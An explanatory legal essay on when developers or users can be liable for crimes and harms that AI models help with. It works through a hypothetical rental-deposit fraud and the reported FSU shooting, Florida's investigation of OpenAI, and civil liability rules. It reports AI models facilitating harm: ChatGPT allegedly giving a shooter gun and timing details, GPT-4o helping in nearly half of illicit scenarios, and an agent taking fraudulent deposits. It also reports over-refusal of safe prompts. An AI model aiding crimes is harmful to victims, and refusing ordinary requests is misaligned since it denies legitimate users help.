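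The assistant who cared only about the wage would probably struggle to avoid liability in England, where indifference is a poor defence for someone who intends to help. In an American federal court, a prosecutor would argue that inventing a lie for five people is active participation, not an ordinary sale. The assistant would answer that they were paid to type and didn't care whether anyone sent a deposit. That argument worked for Peoni, but he had sold notes that could have gone to anyone. The assistant wrote a message that was useful only for deceiving these applicants, so a jury could easily infer purpose. An assistant who also sent the messages might be a principal, since they would have made the false statements themselves.

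It also matters when the helper learns the facts. An assistant who learned only after the messages had gone out that there was just one flat would not be an accomplice to sending them. If the assistant then helped to keep the applicants waiting, that would be new help, given with full knowledge.

If the assistant were human, the two could be guilty of conspiracy as soon as they agreed to cheat the applicants. A clear request for help with the fraud could also be solicitation, though the user's question about whether several applicants *could* pay is probably too tentative. A human assistant could also testify for prosecutors about what the user said on the phone or how they reacted to the schedule, perhaps in return for a lighter sentence. Backpage's chief executive testified against his former colleagues after pleading guilty. A model can only produce more text about the conversation, and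 its explanations are often unreliable.

The same words could therefore lead to two convictions if a person wrote them, but only one if a model did. The difference is greater if the user misunderstood the schedule, because a human assistant who understood the fraud and sent the messages could still be guilty, whereas if a model sent them, there might be no criminal.

### What should an accomplice have to intend?

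Girgis thinks the knowledge test counts too many people as accomplices and the purpose test too few. His two main examples are a cashier who sells a hammer knowing that the buyer will use it for a break-in, and a getaway driver who takes his fee in advance and doesn't care whether the burglary succeeds. He thinks the driver should count as an accomplice and the cashier should not, although both know about the crime and neither wants it for its own sake.

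The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe tries to find a test between knowledge and purpose by separating two effects of an intention. People who intend something usually take steps to bring it about. They also stop reconsidering the decision because of facts they have already weighed. Yaffe argues that an accomplice must intend to aid the crime, but that this intention needs to have only the second effect. A burglar's driver wouldn't fight off a guard to save the burglary, but he has decided to drive, and the fact that there will be a burglary won't make him reconsider.

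Girgis doubts that anyone can intend something without being at all inclined to promote it. He also points out that a cashier who has thought about the break-in and decided to sell the hammer anyway may be just as unwilling to reconsider as the driver. If so, it is hard to say what the driver intends that the cashier does not.

Girgis's own test concerns the principal's plan instead of the crime itself. An accomplice must intend the principal to form or keep a plan to commit the crime, and must not expect or intend the plan to fail. The driver counts as an accomplice because his fee depends on the burglar wanting a getaway. If the burglar began to waver, the driver would have a reason to encourage him. The cashier has no such reason and would just as happily sell the hammer to a carpenter. The condition about failure excludes someone who encourages a killer's plan only so that waiting guards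 can catch the killer.

These tests would divide human assistants in the flat example differently:

| Test | Paid by the hour for any writing | Paid a special fee for the fraud | Wants the fraud to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accomplice | Accomplice | Accomplice |
| Purpose | Not an accomplice | Not an accomplice | Accomplice |
| Yaffe | Unclear | Accomplice | Accomplice |
| Girgis | Not an accomplice | Accomplice | Accomplice |

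All three assistants know about the fraud, and the first two don't care whether it succeeds. Only the knowledge test clearly makes both of them accomplices. Under Girgis's test, an indifferent helper is an accomplice if their reward depends on the principal sticking to a criminal plan, but not if they would be just as happy with honest work.

That seems right for the cashier but less convincing for the hourly assistant, who knowingly wrote a lie to five people. Girgis partly anticipates this problem by noting that hammers have many more innocent uses than secret getaway rides, so a driver is more likely than a cashier to be relying on a criminal plan. The message about the flat is closer to the getaway ride, but an assistant who would earn the same wage for an honest message still doesn't need the user to be a criminal.

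*Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, by Capps, argues that scholars have failed to agree on a test because they are trying to justify punishing one person for what another did. Capps would abolish this form of liability and judge helpers only by their own actions and state of mind. A court would then have to decide whether writing those messages, with what the assistant knew, was itself a crime. The assistant's lie would matter more than how the user paid for it.

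## Can a company be prosecuted for help its model gave?

A company can be guilty as an accomplice, but prosecutors normally rely on something its staff did, such as Backpage's employees editing advertisements. An AI developer's employees usually take no part in a user's chat with its model. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for answers that ChatGPT gave to the man accused of a mass shooting.

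### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others (five in some reports) at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, faces two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). His trial was due to start in October 2026 but has been delayed until June 2027 (Chaney 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Court filings show more than 200 AI messages in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. No jury has yet decided whether Ikner was the gunman or what those messages prove.

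Police1 reports that the suspect asked ChatGPT for homework help and relationship advice, and that the conversations turned to violence only days before the attack. He then allegedly asked how many victims a shooting needs to get media attention. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) quotes his next question, "What about 3 plus at FSU?" ChatGPT replied that a shooting there with three or more victims would almost certainly get national coverage. He also asked how the safeties on shotguns and Glocks work, whether school shooters go to maximum-security prisons, and when the FSU student union is busiest.

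ChatGPT told him that the union would be most crowded between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., according to WLRN (2026). The first shot came at 11:57, three minutes after ChatGPT explained how to take the safety off his shotgun. Orlando Weekly reports that ChatGPT answered the questions about guns and the union within two hours and never questioned their context. None of the messages quoted in these reports states a plan, though the one about three victims at FSU comes close.

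### What Florida is investigating

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026, about two weeks after a civil one. When he announced it, he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) bases the case on the state's law of principals. Under that law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts may count as a principal, as responsible as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier said this covers corporations too, according to *Florida's Attorney General Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI* (KOGO, 2026).

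The first subpoenas asked OpenAI for:

- its policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes, from March 2024 to April 2026
- charts of its senior managers and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT, for three dates including the day of the shooting
- everything it had published about the shooting.

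The charts and lists could help investigators identify people whose state of mind might count as the company's. But the published list of requests does not include safety tests of the model or any record of whether OpenAI's systems had flagged Ikner's account. Without that evidence, prosecutors could learn what staff were supposed to do about a threat and still not know whether anyone had seen one.

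OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. It also says that it contacted law enforcement about the account after the shooting. The point about public sources does little to rebut the charge that ChatGPT helped, because very little help is enough for accomplice liability, but it does more to rebut the charge that anyone meant to help a killer, since hunters also ask how a shotgun's safety works.

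Uthmeier has since extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida students. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. On 8 September Uthmeier said the criminal investigation was continuing and that he expected to send more subpoenas within about a week (FOX 13, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). He had announced no charges against OpenAI or its staff. He also has a civil suit against the company, in which he sought an injunction later that month (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

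### Would a person have faced a murder charge?

Florida's standard jury instruction on principals is stricter than the attorney general's summary. It requires the helper to have had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done. The helper must also have done or said something that was intended to assist or encourage the crime and actually did so.

Suppose a woman on FSU's information desk had answered the same questions by text message. If she had seen only the question about the student union, nobody would charge her, because people ask that when they want a table for lunch. If she had read the whole sequence, she would have had good reason to fear an attack. A prosecutor might well charge her, since a charge requires only probable cause. But to convict her of murder, a jury would have to be sure she intended the shooting to happen. She could say that she took the shooter for a student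 writing about media coverage, or that she was answering messages without much thought.

Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, partly supports Uthmeier's claim. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist who has represented a mass shooter, thinks a person who gave those answers would be an accomplice to murder because the gunman had made his intentions clear. But she explains that in California, where she practises, an accomplice must share the killer's criminal purpose. A person who understood the questions but didn't care would therefore have a defence like that of Lauria, whose answering service treated prostitutes like any other customers.

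Uthmeier has also argued that the company should at least have warned the police about the questions. That is reasonable to expect of a company, and most people would expect it of the woman on the desk. But failing to give a warning doesn't support a murder charge, because American law generally doesn't require people to report a crime that a stranger seems to be planning.

So prosecutors could plausibly charge a person who had read everything with murder, but a conviction is much less certain. Either way, the comparison is of limited use against OpenAI. A person would be guilty because of what they understood and intended while answering. By imagining a person in ChatGPT's place, Uthmeier assumes the state of mind that prosecutors would have to find somewhere in the company.

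### Finding a guilty mind in a company

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes a person's mental state to it. The US Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railway's traffic manager had given illegal rebates to favoured shippers. Under the federal rule, a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. States can require more than this to convict a company. For most serious offences, the *Model Penal Code* requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

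Prosecutors would have the simplest case if an employee had intended to help with the crime. Companies rarely concede such intent, but one did in a civil case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published a manual for contract killers, and a reader followed it when he murdered three people. The publisher accepted, for the early argument in court, that it had intended criminals to use the book, and the court allowed the victims' families to sue. Nothing published about the FSU shooting suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted an attack or read Ikner's messages before it happened.

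OpenAI's staff knew more before a shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, in which eight people died. Michigan Public cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's posts, and that employees considered alerting the police. OpenAI decided against it. It had banned the account months earlier, but the user opened another. In this case, identifiable employees had worried about an identifiable person. But they feared an attack and did not want one, and deciding not to call the police is different from giving advice. The episode also came ten months after the FSU shooting, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in April 2025.

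A court might also add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 and didn't. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so it didn't matter if one employee knew about the cheques and another knew the rule.

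Pooling employees' knowledge works well when different employees know different facts. At OpenAI, one team might know that the model explains how guns work, while another knows that some attackers consult chatbots. Together they would know about a general danger. But pooling can't supply a fact that no employee knew, and apparently nobody knew that this user might attack FSU. Prosecutors could argue that the company knew because the messages were on its servers, though this would treat storing a message as understanding it. Courts are also wary of pooling when the law requires a guilty state of mind. In a 2010 civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, a federal appeals court refused to let jurors combine innocent employees' knowledge.

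Wilful blindness would be a stronger argument if OpenAI had deliberately avoided finding out what users were planning. If managers believed a group of users was probably planning attacks, and switched off the alerts so that nobody would have to read their chats, that could count as knowledge. A general suspicion that some users are dangerous would not be enough. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that Florida's civil suit accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. If that is true, the content of the warnings would matter a great deal. A warning that the model kept helping people who had just talked about killing would be very relevant to the shooting, while a warning that it flatters its users would be almost irrelevant.

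Even wilful blindness would prove only knowledge, and Florida's instruction on principals requires intent. Recklessness is therefore the most realistic basis for a prosecution, but for a different charge. Uthmeier said in April that people must be held accountable if they knew "this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and put profit first. That describes risking other people's lives rather than intending a murder. In Florida it sounds more like manslaughter by culpable negligence, which covers conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or serious injury.

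Prosecutors would still have to show that death was likely, not just possible, and connect OpenAI's choices to the deaths even though a gunman made his own decision to kill in between. The attorney general seems to recognise some of this uncertainty. He said in April that he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable, and that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Only "who knew what" is close to what the law of principals requires.

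### Ford, Uber and two dogs

Prosecutors have rarely won convictions against manufacturers for deaths caused by their technology. After three teenagers died in a fire in a Ford Pinto in 1978, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide. Prosecutors argued that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous but chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company in 1980. Just Security cites the case as a sign of how hard it is to convict a developer.

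The verdict is weaker evidence of that than it looks. The car was five years old, but the law that prosecutors relied on had taken effect only 41 days before the crash. So they had to focus on whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the car in those 41 days, when a recall was already under way. A jury could acquit Ford of that and still think the original design was reckless.

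In other respects the Pinto case was easier than a case against OpenAI would be. Prosecutors could point to one part of one car and describe how to make it safer, and the other driver in the crash had not been trying to kill anyone. A similar case about ChatGPT would need something like a test in which the model kept giving practical advice after a user hinted at a shooting, and evidence that managers saw the result and released the model without applying an available fix.

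In the second case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. Prosecutors instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme, and she pleaded guilty in 2023. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict this pattern.

Just Security concludes that creators are hard to prosecute unless they could clearly foresee the harm or disregarded known risks. But the decision not to charge Uber was one prosecutor's judgement rather than a ruling, and it came eight months before federal crash investigators reported that the car's software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A prosecutor who had read that report might have thought harder about what Uber's engineers knew.

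*People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbour, shows what stronger evidence looks like. The dogs had threatened people or other animals or got out of control about 30 times, and several people had warned their owner, Marjorie Knoller, about them. She admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but she still walked them through her building without muzzles. The California Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of murder without intending to kill, if they are aware that they are endangering someone's life.

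Knoller had been warned about these two dogs in particular. Just Security suggests that a developer might be in a similar position if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to add feasible safeguards. On the published evidence, the British Columbia case is closer to this than the FSU case, but one flagged account is a much weaker warning than the 30 incidents in Knoller's case.

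Federal prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a company for help its model gave. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital currencies, and his remarks don't bind Florida prosecutors.

### Does a failed safety test prove knowledge?

A developer can measure how often its model helps with crimes, as outside researchers have done. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested widely used models for "complicit facilitation", which they define as guidance or support that enables a user to carry out an illegal request. They used real court cases and legal frameworks to write 269 scenarios covering 50 kinds of illegal aim. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave illicit help in nearly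 half the scenarios.

The models were also poor at warning users about the law or steering them towards something legal. They were more likely to help with common, less extreme offences and with crimes against society in general. They helped more when the user gave a deceptive justification. Existing safety training did not reliably solve the problem, and some of it made the problem worse. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so its score is weak evidence of what people can get from ChatGPT now.

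GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time of the FSU shooting, so this result might interest a prosecutor, but OpenAI's own earlier tests would be better evidence. A guilty mind has to exist at the time of the act, and the study appeared seven months after the attack.

Even an earlier test would mainly show knowledge of a general risk. The study measured how often a model helps when a request is illegal, which doesn't reveal how often requests are illegal or which users mean them. Suppose that each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of helping with a serious crime, and that the model has 10 million conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of them helps with a crime is:

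1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Here *p* is the chance for one conversation and *n* is the number of conversations. The developer can be practically certain that its model will help someone commit a serious crime, yet have almost no reason to suspect any particular user. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises for almost any product with millions of users.

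Practical certainty counts as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*, so someone could argue that this developer knows it will contribute to a crime. But a company that builds enough tunnels can be practically certain that a worker will die, and few people would call its directors murderers if they had taken proper precautions. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this statistical knowledge and argues that it is usually less blameworthy than knowing that one's act will harm a particular victim. Courts likewise look for a connection to a particular crime when they decide whether someone is an accomplice, and the Supreme Court did the same in a civil case when it rejected the claims against Twitter.

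A test result is much better evidence of recklessness. A developer that has measured a high rate of help with violent crime can't say it was unaware of the risk, so the dispute would be over whether the risk was justified. Prosecutors would ask how serious the crimes were, what safeguards were available and what the company did after it saw the score. A company that cut a 50% rate on tax evasion to 5% before release would seem much less reckless than one that ignored a 50% rate on mass shootings.

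Using a company's test results to prosecute it discourages testing, because a company that never tests its model leaves less evidence against itself. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this, since a developer may have skipped testing out of laziness rather than fear of what it would find. If the law punishes developers for what their tests reveal, it should also require them to test.

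### Should the law accept a substitute for a guilty mind?

Sheppard wants to allow prosecution based on what she calls the functional equivalent of a guilty mind, when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still generates answers that unequivocally help with it. She notes that American law already treats some accomplices to a dangerous felony as murderers if they were recklessly indifferent to human life. That rule only partly fits chatbots. The indifference requirement seems to fit, since a chatbot is indifferent to the results of its advice, but the accomplice must first be guilty of the felony, which requires a guilty mind.

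The best argument for her proposal is that a company shouldn't be able to eliminate the person who could be guilty of a crime by automating that person's job. An employee who knowingly advised a gunman could be guilty, and in some circumstances so could OpenAI, but if a model gives the same advice, there may be no guilty employee. Courts can't directly observe what a human adviser understood, so they infer it from what was said. It doesn't seem absurd to ask, in a similar way, whether a model's answers took account of the danger in a user's questions.

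Investigators could test this by rerunning the conversation without the question about three victims at FSU and checking whether the model's later answers changed. If it became less cautious without that question, it had probably been responding to the danger. If it gave the same directions either way, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might have recognised the threat and ignored it or never connected the questions. Sheppard's test requires full knowledge, so an oblivious model would pass it more easily than one that had noticed something and tried to be careful. She does quote ChatGPT's statement that it forms no goals, but models' statements about themselves are unreliable.

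Sheppard leaves open whom to punish and how, and in September 2026 Uthmeier proposed an answer. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that under his proposal, a business could be liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime. This would include any company that in practice decides the system's design, training, release or safeguards. A convicted company might have to pay a fine, compensate victims and accept a court-ordered monitor, and Florida might suspend its business in the state.

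There is a good case for penalizing whoever has practical control. The developer, unlike the victims or the police, can change how a model responds to a question about a crowded building, and can do so for millions of users at once. A fine alone would not guarantee that the company made the change, but a monitor could check. Uthmeier said that when a product participates in a crime like this, "the company that built it is not a bystander".

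His office has not published a bill or said what a company would have to know or intend. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that legislators won't consider a bill before their regular session in March 2027, unless someone calls a special session. Such a law could not apply to the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing people under criminal laws passed after the act.

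An early text of New York's RAISE bill, on the safety of the most advanced models, used similar wording. It called for developers to guard against "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One way a model could cause such harm was by acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The text also covered soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime.

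So the bill treated a model's acts as if a human had committed them, but only to define the disasters that developers had to prevent. It did not make the developer guilty of the imagined human's crime, and the FSU shooting would have fallen far below the threshold. The wording also leaves open what the imagined human is assumed to know. If an agent takes five deposits on one flat overnight, that is fraud if the imagined human knew there was only one flat, but an honest mistake if they thought there were five.

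### What could go wrong

The first difficulty with these proposals is fair notice. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, and "participates in a crime" could cover almost anything. ChatGPT might participate by explaining a shotgun's safety, by stating the busiest hours of a public building, or by correcting the spelling in a threatening letter. A developer can't predict which of these answers a user's later actions will make criminal. A narrower law could apply only when the user had already expressed a serious intention to hurt someone, but jurors might disagree about whether even the question about three victims at FSU expressed such an intention.

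A vague law would also encourage developers to refuse harmless requests. Suppose that one in every million people who ask how a shotgun's safety works is planning an attack. A company that refused all of them would turn away 999,999 people with ordinary reasons, such as preventing an accident, and the attacker could still read the manual. Models have refused harmless requests even without the threat of prosecution. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, on safe questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. A developer facing criminal penalties would have a reason to accept more such errors.

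The objection that liability would make models refuse too much is weaker in the FSU case than in general, because the questions allegedly came together. A model could answer each question for most people and still stop answering when one person asks, on the same morning, about death tolls at a university, its busiest building and a shotgun. A law that punished only repeated failures to act on such combinations would put less pressure on developers to refuse every question about guns.

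The most serious objection is that these laws could punish foresight as if it were purpose. OpenAI can foresee that some users will be violent, but so can a company that sells kitchen knives. The UK Supreme Court distinguished foresight from intention in *Jogee*. Convicting a developer of murder because it expected occasional misuse would ignore that distinction and treat the developer like a company that had wanted the deaths.

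Most of these objections depend on the state of mind that Florida chooses to require. The table applies four possible versions of the offence to three imaginary companies whose models all helped a gunman:

| State of mind required | Had no reason to expect the problem | Measured a serious problem and released the model without available safeguards | Staff saw this user's threats and let the help continue |
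|---|---|---|---|
| None | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Knowledge of the particular crime | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if they were practically certain of an attack |
| Purpose | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty unless they wanted the attack |

Recklessness seems the best choice for a new offence because it separates the first company from the other two without treating anyone as having wanted a shooting. Florida should give the offence its own name and a lower penalty than murder, much as New York did for people who knowingly help criminals without sharing their aims. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the company had learned about its model before the attack. For that, test results, which Florida did not request in its first subpoenas, would be more useful than the staff lists it did request.

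## When can someone be liable without proof of intent?

To convict a developer, prosecutors usually have to prove what its staff knew or wanted. An applicant who has lost £800 can sue instead, and many civil claims don't depend on anyone's state of mind. In a negligence claim, the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person. Product liability depends mainly on the condition of the product, so a careful manufacturer may still have to pay for harm caused by a defect. Civil claimants also generally have to show only that their case is more likely true than not.

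### What the claimant must prove

| Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|
| The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care | The thing that caused the harm is a product |
| The defendant did not take reasonable care | The product was defective |
| That failure caused the harm | The defect caused the harm |
| The law compensates this kind of harm | The law compensates this kind of harm |

A court would ask whether a careful landlord would have read the message before sending it, or whether a safely designed model would have written it. Neither claim requires the court to decide who first thought of taking five deposits.

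Learned Hand, the judge in *Peoni*, offered a rough formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could make its model ask how many flats are available before it schedules several deposits. The check would cost £30,000 a year to run and waste £50,000 worth of honest users' time, so *B* is £80,000. If it would prevent 50 frauds of £3,200 each, it would save £160,000, and a careful developer would add it. If most fraudsters would lie about the number of flats, it might prevent only 10 frauds and save £32,000, so leaving it out would not be negligent.

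### Can the applicant get the £800 back?

The applicant's best claim is against the user. English courts can order someone to return money if the person who paid it got nothing for it, whether the recipient is a fraudster or a confused landlord. If the false message led the applicant into a contract, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 may also cover further losses, such as a hotel bill. The user would have to pay for those losses unless they could prove they had reasonable grounds to believe the message. A user who believed the five rows were viewings would be innocent of fraud but would struggle to prove reasonable grounds. The applicant could therefore win without finding out which history of the flat is true.

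A claim against the developer is much harder. English and American courts generally reject negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. The main exceptions are cases where the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, but this applicant had never dealt with the developer. Product liability usually excludes such losses too. Both kinds of claim are more useful to victims of a shooting, because they were physically injured, than to someone who has lost a deposit.

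### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for much wider use of objective standards, under which courts judge conduct without considering what anyone intended. If liability depends on intent and an AI system has none, a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a model. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts would then hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, or to a higher standard where the law already sets one.

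Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that programs don't need the protection people get when the law requires proof of actual intent, because a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person who sent threatening messages had some awareness of their threatening nature. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident.

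They compare the developer of a model that defames someone to the maker of a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. On this view, the developer should test the model, filter harmful output, warn users and fix new problems, and should be liable for foreseeable misuse. The ordinary rules would still apply to the human user. Someone who writes a prompt in order to defame a public figure acts with malice, whatever the model contributed. Likewise, a presumption about the model's intentions wouldn't establish what the flat user meant by "use it".

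A company can still avoid liability under an objective standard. Ayres and Balkin mention Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT output that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing than Ayres and Balkin to treat AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They don't think this requires making AI systems legal persons. Their approach would make evidence from counterfactual tests more relevant in a civil case, while courts following Ayres and Balkin could decide most cases without it.

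### Careful developers and guilty users

Ayres and Balkin are right that a program can't be frightened into silence, but the threat of lawsuits, like that of criminal penalties, could lead its developer to make it refuse harmless requests. Negligence law limits this danger because it requires only reasonable precautions. But jurors who know about a disaster may find it easy to imagine a filter that would have prevented it. Strict product liability is tougher because even a careful developer can be liable for selling a defective product. A careful company might then have to pay damages when a user spent a week disguising a harmful request.

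Ayres and Balkin would apply a test of reasonableness even where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human. Their worked examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern civil liability, but the proposal would be most troubling in criminal law. If prosecutors used the same test, they could convict an engineer of a crime that requires purpose when the engineer had only been careless.

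Objective standards can also draw attention away from the user's guilt. Victims usually sue whoever can pay, and a company may settle before any court decides what the user intended. The company would then absorb blame that belongs to the user, the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. The best protection is to keep compensation separate from punishment. A finding that the developer was careless should not stop prosecutors from trying the user for fraud.

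Pearson's *Whodunit?* instead proposes shielding users from negligence claims while keeping them liable for intentional or reckless misuse, which would give companies more reason to filter out careless uses. His example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly posts a scandalous falsehood that an AI made up. The shield would protect the blogger, but it would also make it harder for the applicants for the flat to win damages for carelessness. They would have to prove what the user knew, even though only the user could easily have checked how many flats there were.

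### Does the user's crime break the chain of causation?

A claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault, and that the fault and the harm are closely enough connected. A later crime by someone else often breaks that connection. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a company they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because the bombers' crime was a separate cause that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

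A defendant can generally be liable for harm from someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the front door without a working lock may share liability for a burglary, because locks exist to keep burglars out. *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) applied similar reasoning to software. A driver hit another car at over 100 miles an hour, allegedly while using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a designer's duty of care can cover foreseeable risks even when a user deliberately misuses the product. It did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

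These rules suggest different results for different versions of a joint plan:

| What happened | Does the user's crime break the chain? |
|---|---|
| The model explained what a deposit is, and the user invented the fraud | Probably |
| The model asked how many flats there were, and the user lied | Probably, because the user defeated a reasonable safeguard |
| The model told five people that the same flat was theirs | Probably not, if the developer should have guarded against rental scams |
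| The company ignored a credible warning about this user | Probably not |

A pending case resembles the last row. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman, suing as Doe, who says she reported a user to OpenAI. According to her complaint, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company is making that argument in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, where it says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

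The user's intent can also return through the "but for" test. In the earlier example, a warning instead of the schedule would have cut the chance of the flat fraud from 90% to 30% for a user who drifted into it, but only to 85% for one who had planned it. If nobody whom the warning failed to stop would have been stopped by the schedule, the chance that a warning would have prevented a fraud that did happen is:

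(chance with schedule − chance with warning) ÷ chance with schedule

This gives 67% for the user who drifted into the fraud and 6% for the user who planned it. The applicant needs more than 50% to win. If the court thinks the two histories are equally likely, the average is 36% and the claim fails. For the claim to succeed, the court would have to be about 73% sure that the user drifted. An applicant who sues the developer therefore doesn't have to prove the user's intent, but may lose because nobody knows when it formed.

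### California bars one excuse

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If a landlord's AI agent took five deposits overnight on one flat in Los Angeles, neither the landlord nor the developer could escape liability by saying that the agent had acted alone.

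The law may not change many results, although the announcement from the bill's author, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), presents it as a simple guardrail. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses found no examples of the defence succeeding. Its example of a failed attempt is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

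Under AB 316, the applicants would still have to prove negligence or another claim, and defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Courts may find it hard to apply, because defendants can't argue that the agent acted alone but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

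### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires a claimant to prove that a product was defective, that there was damage and that the two are linked, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

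The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if a claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

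The directive would not help an applicant who lost a deposit on a flat in Dublin. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, and its preamble expressly rules out liability for pure economic loss alone. Under the preamble, information is also not a product. A company might argue that the false message was only information, and a claimant would reply that the defect lay in the software that wrote and sent it.

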